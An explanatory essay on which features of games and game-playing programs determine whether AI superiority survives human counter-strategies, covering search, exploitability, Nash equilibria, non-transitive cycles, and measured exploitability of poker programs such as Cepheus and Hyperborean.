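# Which features of games and game-playing AI predict whether AI dominance survives human counter-strategy

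## What does it mean for an AI to stay dominant after its opponents adapt?

Computer programs play most well-known board and card games better than any human. They overtook the best players at checkers and chess in the 1990s, at Go in 2016 and at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. In 2025 a program won a long series against the most decorated player of Stratego, a war game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Researchers call such programs superhuman, meaning that they beat the best humans in ordinary play. The term doesn't cover how they do against people who study a program for weak points and devise a plan to beat it specifically.

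Some game-playing programs kept winning after strong players had spent weeks or years trying to beat them, while others lost to people far weaker than the champions they had beaten.

### Policies, values and search

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose a move based on what it observes. In recent programs, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Most of these networks learn through self-play, in which the program plays a very large number of games against itself or its earlier versions, and training shifts probability towards the moves that led to wins. Often the network also produces a value estimate, which is an estimate of how likely the current position is to end in a win.

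A program can play straight from its policy, with one pass through the network per move, or it can first search ahead from the current position. The number of possible sequences of moves and replies soon grows too large to search completely, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with its value estimate. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows two replies, which leave the program with winning chances of 90% and 20%, while move B allows replies that leave it with 60% and 50%. The opponent's best reply to A leaves the program with 20%, so the program should play B, which leaves it with at least 50%, even though A could lead to the highest winning chance.

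Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) that this procedure would always find the optimal move if the values at the ends of the tree were exact. In practice they are estimates, and if the network badly misjudges a kind of position, the search will make the same error unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. Go programs use a variant called Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position to the tree at a time and searches deeper where the play looks promising. The number of these steps, called visits, measures how much the program searched before choosing a move.

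Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players see the full state of the game. Poker has imperfect information because some cards are hidden, and so does any game that hides pieces or parts of a map. Looking ahead is harder in these games because a move's value depends on how often the player makes it. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) give the example of bluffing, which every competitive poker strategy needs but which is a bad strategy if done all the time. A poker program therefore has to make each move with the right frequency, while a chess program needs to find one good move. Almost all the games in this comparison are two-player and zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

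### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average strength is its mean result against the opponents it actually meets. Its worst-case strength is its lowest average result against any possible opponent, including one designed with full knowledge of the program. The opponent that produces this lowest result is called the best response to the program. The program's exploitability is the amount it loses to the best response, compared with equilibrium play.

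Match results and Elo ratings, the usual scale in chess and Go, measure average strength. An Elo rating reduces a player's wins and losses to one number, which predicts results well as long as higher-rated players tend to beat lower-rated ones. Timbers and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, warn that results can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and that head-to-head play is then a poor guide. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that games against a fixed set of test opponents can reward a brittle program that exploits those opponents' particular flaws but is itself exploitable.

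Poker provides the clearest measurements of how much a program's results against other programs can differ from its resistance to exploitation. Results are counted in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) compared Act1 and Slumbot, which had finished second and third in the previous annual computer poker competition. They were statistically level head to head, within 0.02 big blinds per hand. But Slumbot did 1.3 big blinds per hand worse than Act1 against an opponent that searched for each program's mistakes using a technique called local best response. This technique finds only a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter could win, so the true gap may differ, but the direct match showed no sign of a gap.

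In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) applied the same technique to that year's leading programs and found that a worst-case opponent would take more from them than from a player who folds every hand. Programs that grouped similar cards together to save computation lost over three big blinds per hand. By comparison, the program that decisively beat four top professionals in 2017 won by about 0.15 big blinds per hand.

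Nobody can compute the exact best response to a program in a game as large as Go, so researchers approximate it with an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat that program. An exploiter that wins proves that the program has a weakness, but one that fails may just have had too little training.

The strict worst case is also a more demanding test than necessary. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program loses to some sequence of moves, and what matters in practice is how hard that sequence is to find. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose three graded standards in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A program is human-robust if no opponent can push it into game-losing blunders that a human would not make. It has high training-compute robustness if training a successful exploiter takes a great deal of computation, and high inference-compute robustness if it can overcome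 its weaknesses efficiently by computing more during play. For human opponents, the relevant worst case is narrower still, because it includes only plans that people can discover, with or without a computer's help, and then carry out at the board.

### Two ways for humans to adapt

People can respond to a stronger program by becoming better players in general, as Go players have. *Computers and Chess Masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises two earlier studies of Go. Choi and colleagues found that move quality was roughly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. In a natural experiment, Shin and colleagues found that Korean army players without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers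 with access did, which is decent evidence that the software caused the gain.

In a smaller example from chess, four current and former world champions studied positions that illustrated ideas in the play of AlphaZero, a self-taught program. Afterwards they chose its preferred moves more often (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*).

None of this comes close to closing the gap between humans and the best programs. *Opening Strategies in the Game of Go from Feudalism to Superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win roughly one game in 1,600 against it. The exact odds are not very reliable, because a rating that high can come only from matches between programs, but a person who repeatedly beats such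 a program is almost certainly not doing it by playing better Go.

A counter-strategy is a way of playing chosen because it beats one particular opponent, whether or not it is good play in general. Games against other players can show the difference. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an exploiter against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The exploiter won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to amateurs, whom a generally better player would have beaten. Wang and colleagues see this pattern as the mark of a real attack, and would hesitate to call a method an attack if it merely produced a stronger Go player than KataGo with less compute.

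Counter-strategies differ from general skill in two ways. They can spread quickly, because other players only have to copy the person who found one. They can also work against programs other than the original target, because programs that learned in similar ways may share a weakness.

How long a counter-strategy keeps working depends partly on whether the AI changes while opponents play and study it. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) kept their Stratego program frozen during its match against the champion, Pim Niemeijer. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, and spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

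A frozen program follows the same procedure in the last game as in the first. This does not make it predictable, since a Stratego or poker program draws many of its moves at random, and a program that uses search computes a new answer for each position. An updated system receives corrections after weaknesses are found, sometimes overnight during a match and sometimes months later in a new version.

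### Three families of program

KataGo is representative of the search engines that dominate chess and Go. Its network outputs a policy and a value estimate, and Monte Carlo tree search uses both to pick a move. Self-play training teaches the policy to imitate the moves this search favors and the value estimate to predict the winner. Not all of these engines learn this way, but they all choose moves by looking ahead.

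Libratus, the poker program that Brown and Sandholm built for the 2017 match, tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to work through even once, so Libratus solved a simplified version in advance and used the solution as a blueprint. Later in each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy during play. Overnight, it worked out responses to bet sizes that the professionals had favoured but the blueprint had left out.

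The third family plays real-time games from a learned policy, without search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a recent example. Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid. Each player sees only the territory near their own, and both players move every half second. The agent is a network of about 15 million parameters that ran on a laptop processor. It learned by playing its current self, with a win or a loss as the only reward.

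The families overlap. Libratus both approximates an equilibrium and uses search. KataGo and the Generals.io agent were both trained with self-play, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe the superhuman programs for checkers, chess and Go as attempts to approximate an equilibrium too. A difference in results between two families could therefore come from any of several methods, or from the games themselves.

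### Four proposed explanations

Any of these explanations must take into account how hard people tried to beat the AI. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many Go enthusiasts and professionals used it as a sparring partner and analysis tool, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. An AI's continued dominance is evidence of robustness only if its opponents had the time, the access and a reason to look for a counter-strategy.

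The first explanation is that search keeps a program dominant, because a program that looks ahead can see a trap that its network would have walked into. Wang and colleagues note that this is trivially true with unlimited search, since such a program would never make a mistake, so the claim is informative only for amounts of search that a computer can perform during a game. Evidence against it would include a searching program that keeps losing to a counter-strategy even with very large amounts of search, or a policy without search that stays ahead of determined opponents. A drop in losses as search increases is weaker support than it seems, because more search may only steer a program away from the dangerous positions. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they hate mushrooms, whatever their skill at telling them apart.

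The second candidate explanation is a game-theoretic guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game with no built-in advantage for either side, a player at an exact Nash equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so opponents cannot gain an edge by studying that player. A program that aims for an equilibrium but misses it can still be exploited, as the poker programs of 2016 showed. The explanation would fail if opponents consistently beat a program whose measured exploitability was very low. It would matter much less if programs without the guarantee held up equally well under the same scrutiny. Pluribus, the program in Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper, beat professionals at six-player poker, where the guarantee does not apply.

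On the third account, dominance lasts because developers repair weaknesses faster than people find new ones. This explanation would be less plausible if a program kept winning through a long period of serious study without being updated, or if a program lost to each new attack despite repeated repairs.

The fourth explanation, coverage, is that a program is safe against the kinds of play it met in training and fragile against others. Wang and colleagues conjecture that one of their attacks worked because it produced games very unlike those of KataGo's self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that practice against a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. The explanation can become circular, since after any defeat one can say that training must have missed something. Testing it requires a description of the training that does not depend on the result. With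 such a description, it would count against the explanation if a program still lost to a line of play that its training had included many times, or if a program that had only ever practised against its current self withstood a wide range of opponents who were trying to break it.

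## Which properties of a game leave room for counter-strategies?

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Every choice loses to some other choice, so a player can avoid exploitation only by choosing at random. Games that contain cycles like this are non-transitive. In a fully transitive game, if player A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so all players can be ranked in a single order.

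When a weak player uses a counter-strategy to beat a strong program, the result is a cycle in which the weak player beats the program, the program beats human experts, and the experts beat the weak player. A game therefore leaves room for counter-strategies against the best programs to the extent that such cycles still occur at the highest levels of play.

Cycles also interfere with training. In self-play, a program learns to beat its latest version. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this produces overall progress only if beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without improving overall.

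Go has cycles as well. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) compared partial versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with Zen, an earlier commercial program. A version that used only AlphaGo's value estimates beat one that used only its policy, the policy-only version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value-only version. The complete AlphaGo beat all three, so the cycle did not include the strongest program.

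### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy have most of their cycles at middling skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and the width at each height represents how much the strategies there beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, widest in the middle, and narrower again towards the best play.

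One argument starts from what keeps people interested in a game. Practice has to pay off, which requires a transitive component, meaning that stronger players generally beat weaker ones. Players also need several workable styles, which produces cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. As players improve, skill matters more relative to style. If this is right, the number of strategies that can counter a program falls from many when it is merely good to few when it is close to the best play.

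Czarnecki and colleagues proved one part of this picture, that very long cycles exist. Their proof treats moves as a way to send messages. A player who chooses among *A* moves conveys log₂(*A*) bits of information, so a choice between two moves conveys one bit. A game is *n*-bit communicative if each player can convey *n* bits to the other while a win and a loss are both still possible. Let *N* be 2ⁿ rounded down to a whole number. The theorem says that, for any table of wins, draws and losses among *N* players, an *n*-bit communicative game contains *N* strategies whose results against one another match the table.

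The construction gives each strategy a number and a copy of the table. Each strategy encodes its own number in its first moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result and play to produce it. The table can contain any results, so it can specify a cycle in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The game therefore contains a cycle of length 2ⁿ.

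Tic-tac-toe has 5.58 bits, enough to realise any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues split the board into two halves of 180 points each, leave the middle point empty, and let each player place stones only on their own half. The order in which a player fills 180 points carries log₂(180!) bits, a little over 1,000. No stones have been captured by then, and a player whom the table assigns a loss can still resign, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For StarCraft (a strategy game), Dota (a team battle game) and Quake (a shooter), they assume 60 actions per second for ten minutes, each carrying one bit, such as by a slight turn, which gives at least 36,000 bits.

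These numbers are weak evidence about counter-strategies to strong programs. The strategies in the proof spend the opening sending messages, then lose on purpose whenever the table requires it. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that such strategies are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because the first choice ends the game, yet it is entirely cyclic. The number of bits mostly reflects how long a game lasts and how many moves it offers, so we can't use it to infer how many cycles remain near the top.

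A second calculation, for tic-tac-toe, comes closer. Czarnecki and colleagues considered only players that look ahead a fixed number of moves and found that the bound on cycle length fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead. That fits the hypothesis, but a computer can search tic-tac-toe to the end, which is impossible in chess or Go.

### Measuring the shape in nine games

To look for the shape in actual results, Czarnecki and colleagues developed Nash clustering, which starts from a table of how a set of strategies fare against one another. The method finds the table's Nash equilibrium, which may mix several strategies, and puts every strategy with a share in it into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process until none remain. All three choices in rock-paper-scissors land in one cluster, while each cluster in a fully transitive game holds a single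 strategy. The size of a cluster measures how cyclic play is at that level, and each cluster, taken as a group, does at least as well as any later one.

They applied this to StarCraft II and eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For the board games, they generated about 2,000 players from two standard search methods, varying how far each player searched and the random seed that settled its arbitrary choices. They also included players that tried to lose. After removing players with identical results, they had about 1,000 per game.

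In all nine games, the largest clusters were at intermediate strength. Artificial games showed different patterns. In Blotto, where each player secretly divides units among several fields and wins the fields where they have more, clusters kept growing as play improved. Even 3×3 Go had no single best way of playing, since its strongest clusters contained more than one strategy.

The main limit on this evidence is that the researchers chose the strategies. The random seed affected the first search method only when the search failed to reach the end of the game, so the deepest searchers had the least variety. The sampling may therefore explain part of the narrowing at the top. None of the board-game players had trained to beat a particular strong opponent. An exploiter like the one Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo would form a cycle with the strongest and some of the weakest players,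 but a sample of general-purpose searchers would probably not include one.

The StarCraft II data have a different problem. They come from 900 agents that DeepMind produced while training its AlphaStar program. Because later agents learned to beat earlier ones, the first agents look as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern describes these agents better than it describes StarCraft II.

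### How many opponents training needs

The width of the top also affects how a program should train. Czarnecki and colleagues first analysed an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all of them. The new strategy can't come from a layer below the strongest member's, since it would lose to that member. It can come from the same layer, but the population eventually contains that whole layer, and then only a strategy from a higher layer can beat every member.

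Training therefore reaches the best play if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. Since layers narrow towards the top, a program that starts out strong needs fewer opponents.

They then simulated this on the tables of results from the nine games, using a rule that always added the weakest strategy able to beat the population on average. With small populations, training kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, it reached the best strategies in almost every case. A purely transitive game needed only one opponent, while no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

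Czarnecki and colleagues infer from this that a program with built-in advantages, such as search or initial training on human games, can get by with simpler training. When they apply this idea to real systems, they assume that each project reached roughly the best play its method allows. KataGo's losses to an opponent trained to exploit it make that assumption doubtful for Go.

Measurements of trained programs suggest that room for counter-strategies depends partly on the game. *GARIP* (2026) trained policies with plain self-play, froze them and measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat them. In Connect Four the opponent's win rate stayed at 79%. In a piece-dropping game on a 3×4 board it fell from 52% to 28% as self-play continued. The paper attributes this difference to self-play not cycling in the smaller game. But a smaller game is also easier to learn completely, so the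 comparison can't show whether the lack of cycling or the smaller size caused the drop.

### Cycles in human games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* that every strategy in the nine-game study was artificial and that engines imitate weak human players poorly. They analysed over a billion human games from two online chess servers. Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and rarer above and below that range, as the spinning-top hypothesis implies.

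However, Sanjaya and colleagues treat each band of similarly rated players as one strategy, which averages over very different styles. Where two bands had never played each other, the researchers used the result predicted by the Elo formula. That formula always ranks players transitively, so using it for missing games between distant ratings would hide cycles.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, analyzed individual players' results in 4.7 million online games between strong chess players and 1.7 million tournament StarCraft games. Few pairs of players meet often, so most estimates of who beats whom are noisy. Among pairs with more than 80 games, chess looked fully transitive. StarCraft also had a strong transitive component, but it remained less transitive than chess even among pairs with more than 200 games.

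Strong players who often face each other probably play in similar ways, which makes a strict hierarchy among them more likely. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that similar competitors tend towards such a hierarchy when small differences in play produce small differences in results. A counter-strategy aimed at one program meets neither condition, because it is unlike ordinary play and can turn a near-certain loss into a win. A program that beats every human expert can therefore have a large weakness even if the experts' results against each other are transitive.

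Programs can form cycles even when they search. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with AlphaZero's self-play method. Three successive versions formed a cycle, each beating one of the others and losing to the other, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games, but 54 wins in 100 could easily be chance, so the evidence for this cycle is weak.

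Training opponents to approximate a best response gave a better measurement. These opponents won 25.53% of games against the standard program and 8.41% against a program trained on a population of opponents.

### Perfect and hidden information

Other features of a game affect how likely a strong program is to have a weakness, or how easily a person can find and exploit one. Few experiments vary one feature while holding the rest fixed, so predictions about their effects rely mostly on reasoning from the rules.

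A finite game with perfect information and no chance has an optimal strategy that needs no randomness. Working backwards from every finished position would give each position one fixed result under best play. A player who always preserves that result could announce their strategy in advance and still get at least that result.

Perfect information should favour a program whose play is nearly perfect, since an opponent gains nothing by predicting correct moves. It doesn't protect a program that makes mistakes, because an opponent who finds one can see the whole board and steer towards the same kind of position again.

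In games with simultaneous moves, as in games with hidden information, a player usually has to make each move with the right frequency. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The opponent is exploiting how often the program makes each move, so the program can't fix the problem by correcting a single bad move.

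To be unexploitable in Blotto, a player has to play every rearrangement of an allocation among the fields equally often. Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar shape, with no narrowing at the top, in Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a three-card deck. Chance may explain part of this, because they estimated each result from 100 simulated deals and found elsewhere that adding noise to a transitive game also made the clusters grow.

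These games should therefore leave more weaknesses in strong programs, and the narrowing near the top may not apply to them. But the weaknesses should be harder for people to find, because an opponent has to play many rounds to estimate how often the program makes each choice, often without seeing the hidden cards. A person who changes their play to exploit a weakness also becomes more predictable.

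*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in Street Fighter, a fighting game in which both players act at once. The researchers froze trained policies, then trained exploiters to beat them and had people try to do the same. Training the policies against a range of opponents helped, but producing one that resisted exploitation remained difficult with the methods tested. Street Fighter also demands split-second decisions, so the result can't be attributed to simultaneous moves alone.

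### Chance

Chance narrows the gap in results between strong and weak players. If luck alone decides half of all games and a program wins 90% of the rest, it wins 70% overall. Its opponents therefore win individual games, and sometimes short matches, without having found any weakness.

Luck also makes real weaknesses harder to detect, because it pulls win rates toward 50%. Suppose luck decides half the games, and a counter-strategy raises a human's win rate in the other half from 10% to 30%. The human's overall win rate rises only from 30% to 40%, and confirming that improvement takes about six times as many games as it would without luck. In a game of chance, people should therefore win more individual games against a dominant program but take longer to work out how to beat it reliably.

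### Available actions and time per move

More actions per turn mean more possible strategies. Li and colleagues put the number of possible lines of play at about 10¹²⁸ for chess, 10¹⁵⁰ for Xiangqi and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. In a larger game, self-play covers a smaller share of the positions an opponent could reach, which should leave more unfamiliar positions where a program may make mistakes. But a person also has more to search through, and most unusual moves are bad. A large game should favour the human only when the program's weaknesses follow a pattern that a person can recognise and repeat.

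Short time limits should favour the program. A policy that picks a move in a few milliseconds loses little when players act every half second, as in Generals.io, but a person may know the right counter-strategy and still be too slow to carry it out. Longer time limits let people plan, but they also give a program more time to search. Which side gains more depends on whether extra search corrects the mistake the human is trying to exploit.

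### Fixed rules and a fast simulator

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the suitability of games for training to repeatable interaction, clear objectives and large-scale feedback. A fast simulator lets a program play far more games than any person could, which should make it stronger and leave fewer gaps in its experience. The same survey warns that self-play can produce brittle competence, since extra games help only if they include different kinds of play. When the program is public, a fast simulator also helps attackers, who can use it to train an exploiter against their own copy.

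Training in a simulator also depends on the rules staying the same. According to *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the well-known self-play systems assume that the game's structure is fixed. Chess and Go rules rarely change, but video game publishers regularly adjust units and abilities. After such a change, a program that is no longer training still plays as it learned to under the old rules, while people can read the new rules and adjust at once. Stable rules should help a program keep its lead, but under them a counter-strategy also keeps working until the program changes.

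## What does playing near a Nash equilibrium guarantee?

The game-theoretic explanation rests on the guarantee that a player at a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game doesn't lose on average. Poker researchers have come very close to an equilibrium in one popular form of the game, and in larger forms they can estimate how far a program is from one. The guarantee has conditions, though, and a player who has it may still win very little from weak opponents.

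### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Let *v*(*p*, *q*) be a program's average result per game when it plays strategy *p* and its opponent plays *q*. In a zero-sum game the opponent's average result is −*v*(*p*, *q*), so the best response to *p* is the *q* that makes *v*(*p*, *q*) smallest.

The rock-paper-scissors program from earlier plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an opponent who always plays rock breaks even, because wins against scissors cancel losses to paper. Always playing scissors loses an average of 0.25 per game, and always playing paper gains 0.25. Mixing the three gives an average of these results, which can't exceed 0.25, so always playing paper is the best response. In other games too, an exploiter never needs to randomise against a fixed strategy, even if that strategy is itself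 random.

A pair of strategies *p*ₑ and *q*ₑ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every *p* and *q*,

*v*(*p*, *q*ₑ) ≤ *v*(*p*ₑ, *q*ₑ) ≤ *v*(*p*ₑ, *q*)

The left inequality means that the program can't raise its expected payoff by moving away from *p*ₑ, and the right one means that the opponent can't lower it by moving away from *q*ₑ. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random.

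A game can have several equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game they all give the same average result, called the game value, *V*. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that

max over *p* of [min over *q* of *v*(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *v*(*p*, *q*)] = *V*

On the left, the program announces its strategy and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent announces first. Since the two sides are equal, announcing a strategy does not put a player at a disadvantage if the player chose it well and keeps the individual random draws secret.

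A strategy's exploitability is the gap between the game value and its worst result:

exploitability of *p* = *V* − min over *q* of *v*(*p*, *q*)

The game value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so the program that favours rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. The uniform strategy has an exploitability of 0 because it wins, ties and loses equally often against any choice.

In many games one seat is better than the other, so researchers average exploitability over both. The two seats' values are equal and opposite, so *V* cancels out, and exploitability is the best response's average winnings over the two seats. *Approximate exploitability* notes that this lets researchers measure how exploitable a program is without first solving the game.

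### What the guarantee covers

If a player uses an equilibrium strategy in each seat, plays both seats equally often and makes fresh random draws in every game, its expected total is at least zero against any opponent. This holds whether the opponent found its strategy by luck, by years of study or by running a computer on a full copy of the program. It also holds if the opponent changes strategy from game to game. If the player only approximates an equilibrium and has an exploitability of ε, it can lose at most ε per game on average. These guarantees concern averages, so an unlucky equilibrium player can still lose a match.

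*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) tests the equilibrium of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against a "nit", a very cautious player who bets and calls only with the king. The equilibrium loses 1/18 of a chip per hand when it acts first and wins 1/18 when it acts second. These results equal the value of each seat, so the equilibrium breaks even against the nit if it plays both seats equally often.

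The guarantee fails with three players. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. Everyone picking heads is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone. But if two players both switch to tails, the player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy loses two chips. This loss requires two opponents to switch together, which can't happen in a two-player game.

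The guarantee can also fail with two players if the game isn't zero-sum, because a change by one player can hurt both. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, but keeping left doesn't protect a driver if the other keeps right.

### Cepheus and heads-up limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a capped number of raises. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a program, Cepheus, whose strategy is so close to equilibrium that the paper called the game "essentially weakly solved". The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging equivalent ones.

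Cepheus's strategy came from an algorithm called CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization. The algorithm plays against itself many times and, at each decision point, keeps a running total for every action, called its regret, of how much better it would have done by always taking that action. The next time it reaches that point, it chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. In the ordinary version of the algorithm, folding's regret would have to rise from −20 to above zero before the algorithm tried folding again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so it tries folding again as soon as folding would have done better than its current strategy.

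Counterfactual regret minimization also avoids the cycling that can stall self-play, because it uses its average strategy over all rounds of play. If a learner keeps switching from rock to paper to scissors, for example, its average strategy is uniform, which is the equilibrium. With CFR+, Bowling and colleagues found that the latest strategies also came close to equilibrium, so they skipped the averaging.

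The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and went through the whole game 1,579 times. The researchers then calculated the exact best response to check the result. This is a one-player problem because the program's strategy is fixed. The computer works backwards from the end of the game and picks the most profitable action at each point, weighting each hand the program could hold by how likely the program is to have played that way with it. The best response won 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

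Bowling and colleagues chose one thousandth of a big blind as their threshold for "essentially" solved by imagining a person who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off. That comes to about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so after *n* games the average result has a standard deviation of 5/√*n*. A one-sided 95% test needs a gap of 1.64 standard deviations:

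1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game

A person who played the best response perfectly for a lifetime would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of ending up behind. The calculation also put the value of the game at between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game in the dealer's favour.

Cepheus is the clearest case for the game-theoretic explanation of lasting dominance. The program plays from a stored table of about 11 terabytes, so it doesn't need to search during play or receive corrections afterwards, and even an opponent with a copy of the table would have almost nothing to exploit. But its training also covered everything an opponent could do, because CFR+ passed through every decision point in the game on every iteration. Its dominance could therefore come from the equilibrium guarantee, the coverage, or both.

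### Lower bounds for no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far too large for computing an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* introduced local best response, a simple exploiter that needs no training.

The exploiter keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands the program might hold. At first, every hand that doesn't conflict with the exploiter's own cards is equally likely. Each time the program acts, the exploiter multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the program always raises with aces and raises one time in ten with a particular weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over that hand by ten.

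To choose its own action, the exploiter assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards, although the program may fold immediately. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to call and the exploiter has a 50% chance of winning. Checking is worth 5 chips. If it bets 10 instead, the program might fold 40% of the time. The hands that the program keeps are stronger, so the exploiter might then win only 40% of the time. Betting is worth

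0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 5.2 chips

so the exploiter bets.

Since local best response plays legal poker, the true best response must win at least as much. The winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. But the method needs the program's exact probabilities for every hand it could hold. A human opponent doesn't have these, so a professional might win much less.

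How much a program lost depended heavily on the actions available to the exploiter. Here are its winnings, in big blinds per hand, against Hyperborean 2014 (a competition program from the University of Alberta), Act1, and a program that distinguished every card but planned for only four actions:

| Exploiter's options | Hyperborean 2014 | Act1 | Program with full card information |
|---|---|---|---|
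| Fold or call only, all four betting rounds | 0.72 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, last two rounds | 3.85 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 0.57 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 4.68 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

With 56 bet sizes available from the start, the exploiter won 0.57 big blinds per hand from Hyperborean. When it had to check or call through the first two rounds, it won 4.68. The exploiter is greedy and tends to bet too early, before it has learned much about Hyperborean's cards or got Hyperborean to put more chips in the pot. Hyperborean was the same program in both tests, so the lower figure reflects a weakness in the exploiter.

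Most of the weakness came from programs grouping similar hands and treating them as identical. Using only bet sizes that Hyperborean was designed to handle, the exploiter won 4.79 big blinds per hand from it, about as much as it won using all 56 bet sizes.

The program with full card information had the opposite flaw. It could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in, and it had to treat any other bet as one of these. An exact best response limited to the same four actions won only 0.09 big blinds per hand against it, so the program was fairly close to an equilibrium of its simplified game. In the real game, an exploiter won 2.40 big blinds per hand, and an exploiter limited to seven actions, including bets of two, four and eight times the pot, still won 1.85.

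An equilibrium of a simplified game protects only against opponents who stay within that game. Real opponents have more strategies, so the minimum in the exploitability formula can only stay the same or fall. The size of the loss depends on how well the program handles moves missing from the simplified game. Lisý and Bowling tried treating an unfamiliar bet as one of the nearest familiar ones, chosen at random, which reduced the program's loss only to about 1.98 big blinds per hand.

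The same program shows how uninformative a lower bound can be. In the four-action game, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to an opponent that the exact best response beat by 0.09.

### Learning a best response

Local best response relies on poker-specific rules. *Approximate exploitability* replaced these with a neural network and a tree search trained to beat one fixed program, so that the method could apply to other games. When the program has hidden cards, the search samples them using the probabilities implied by the program's strategy.

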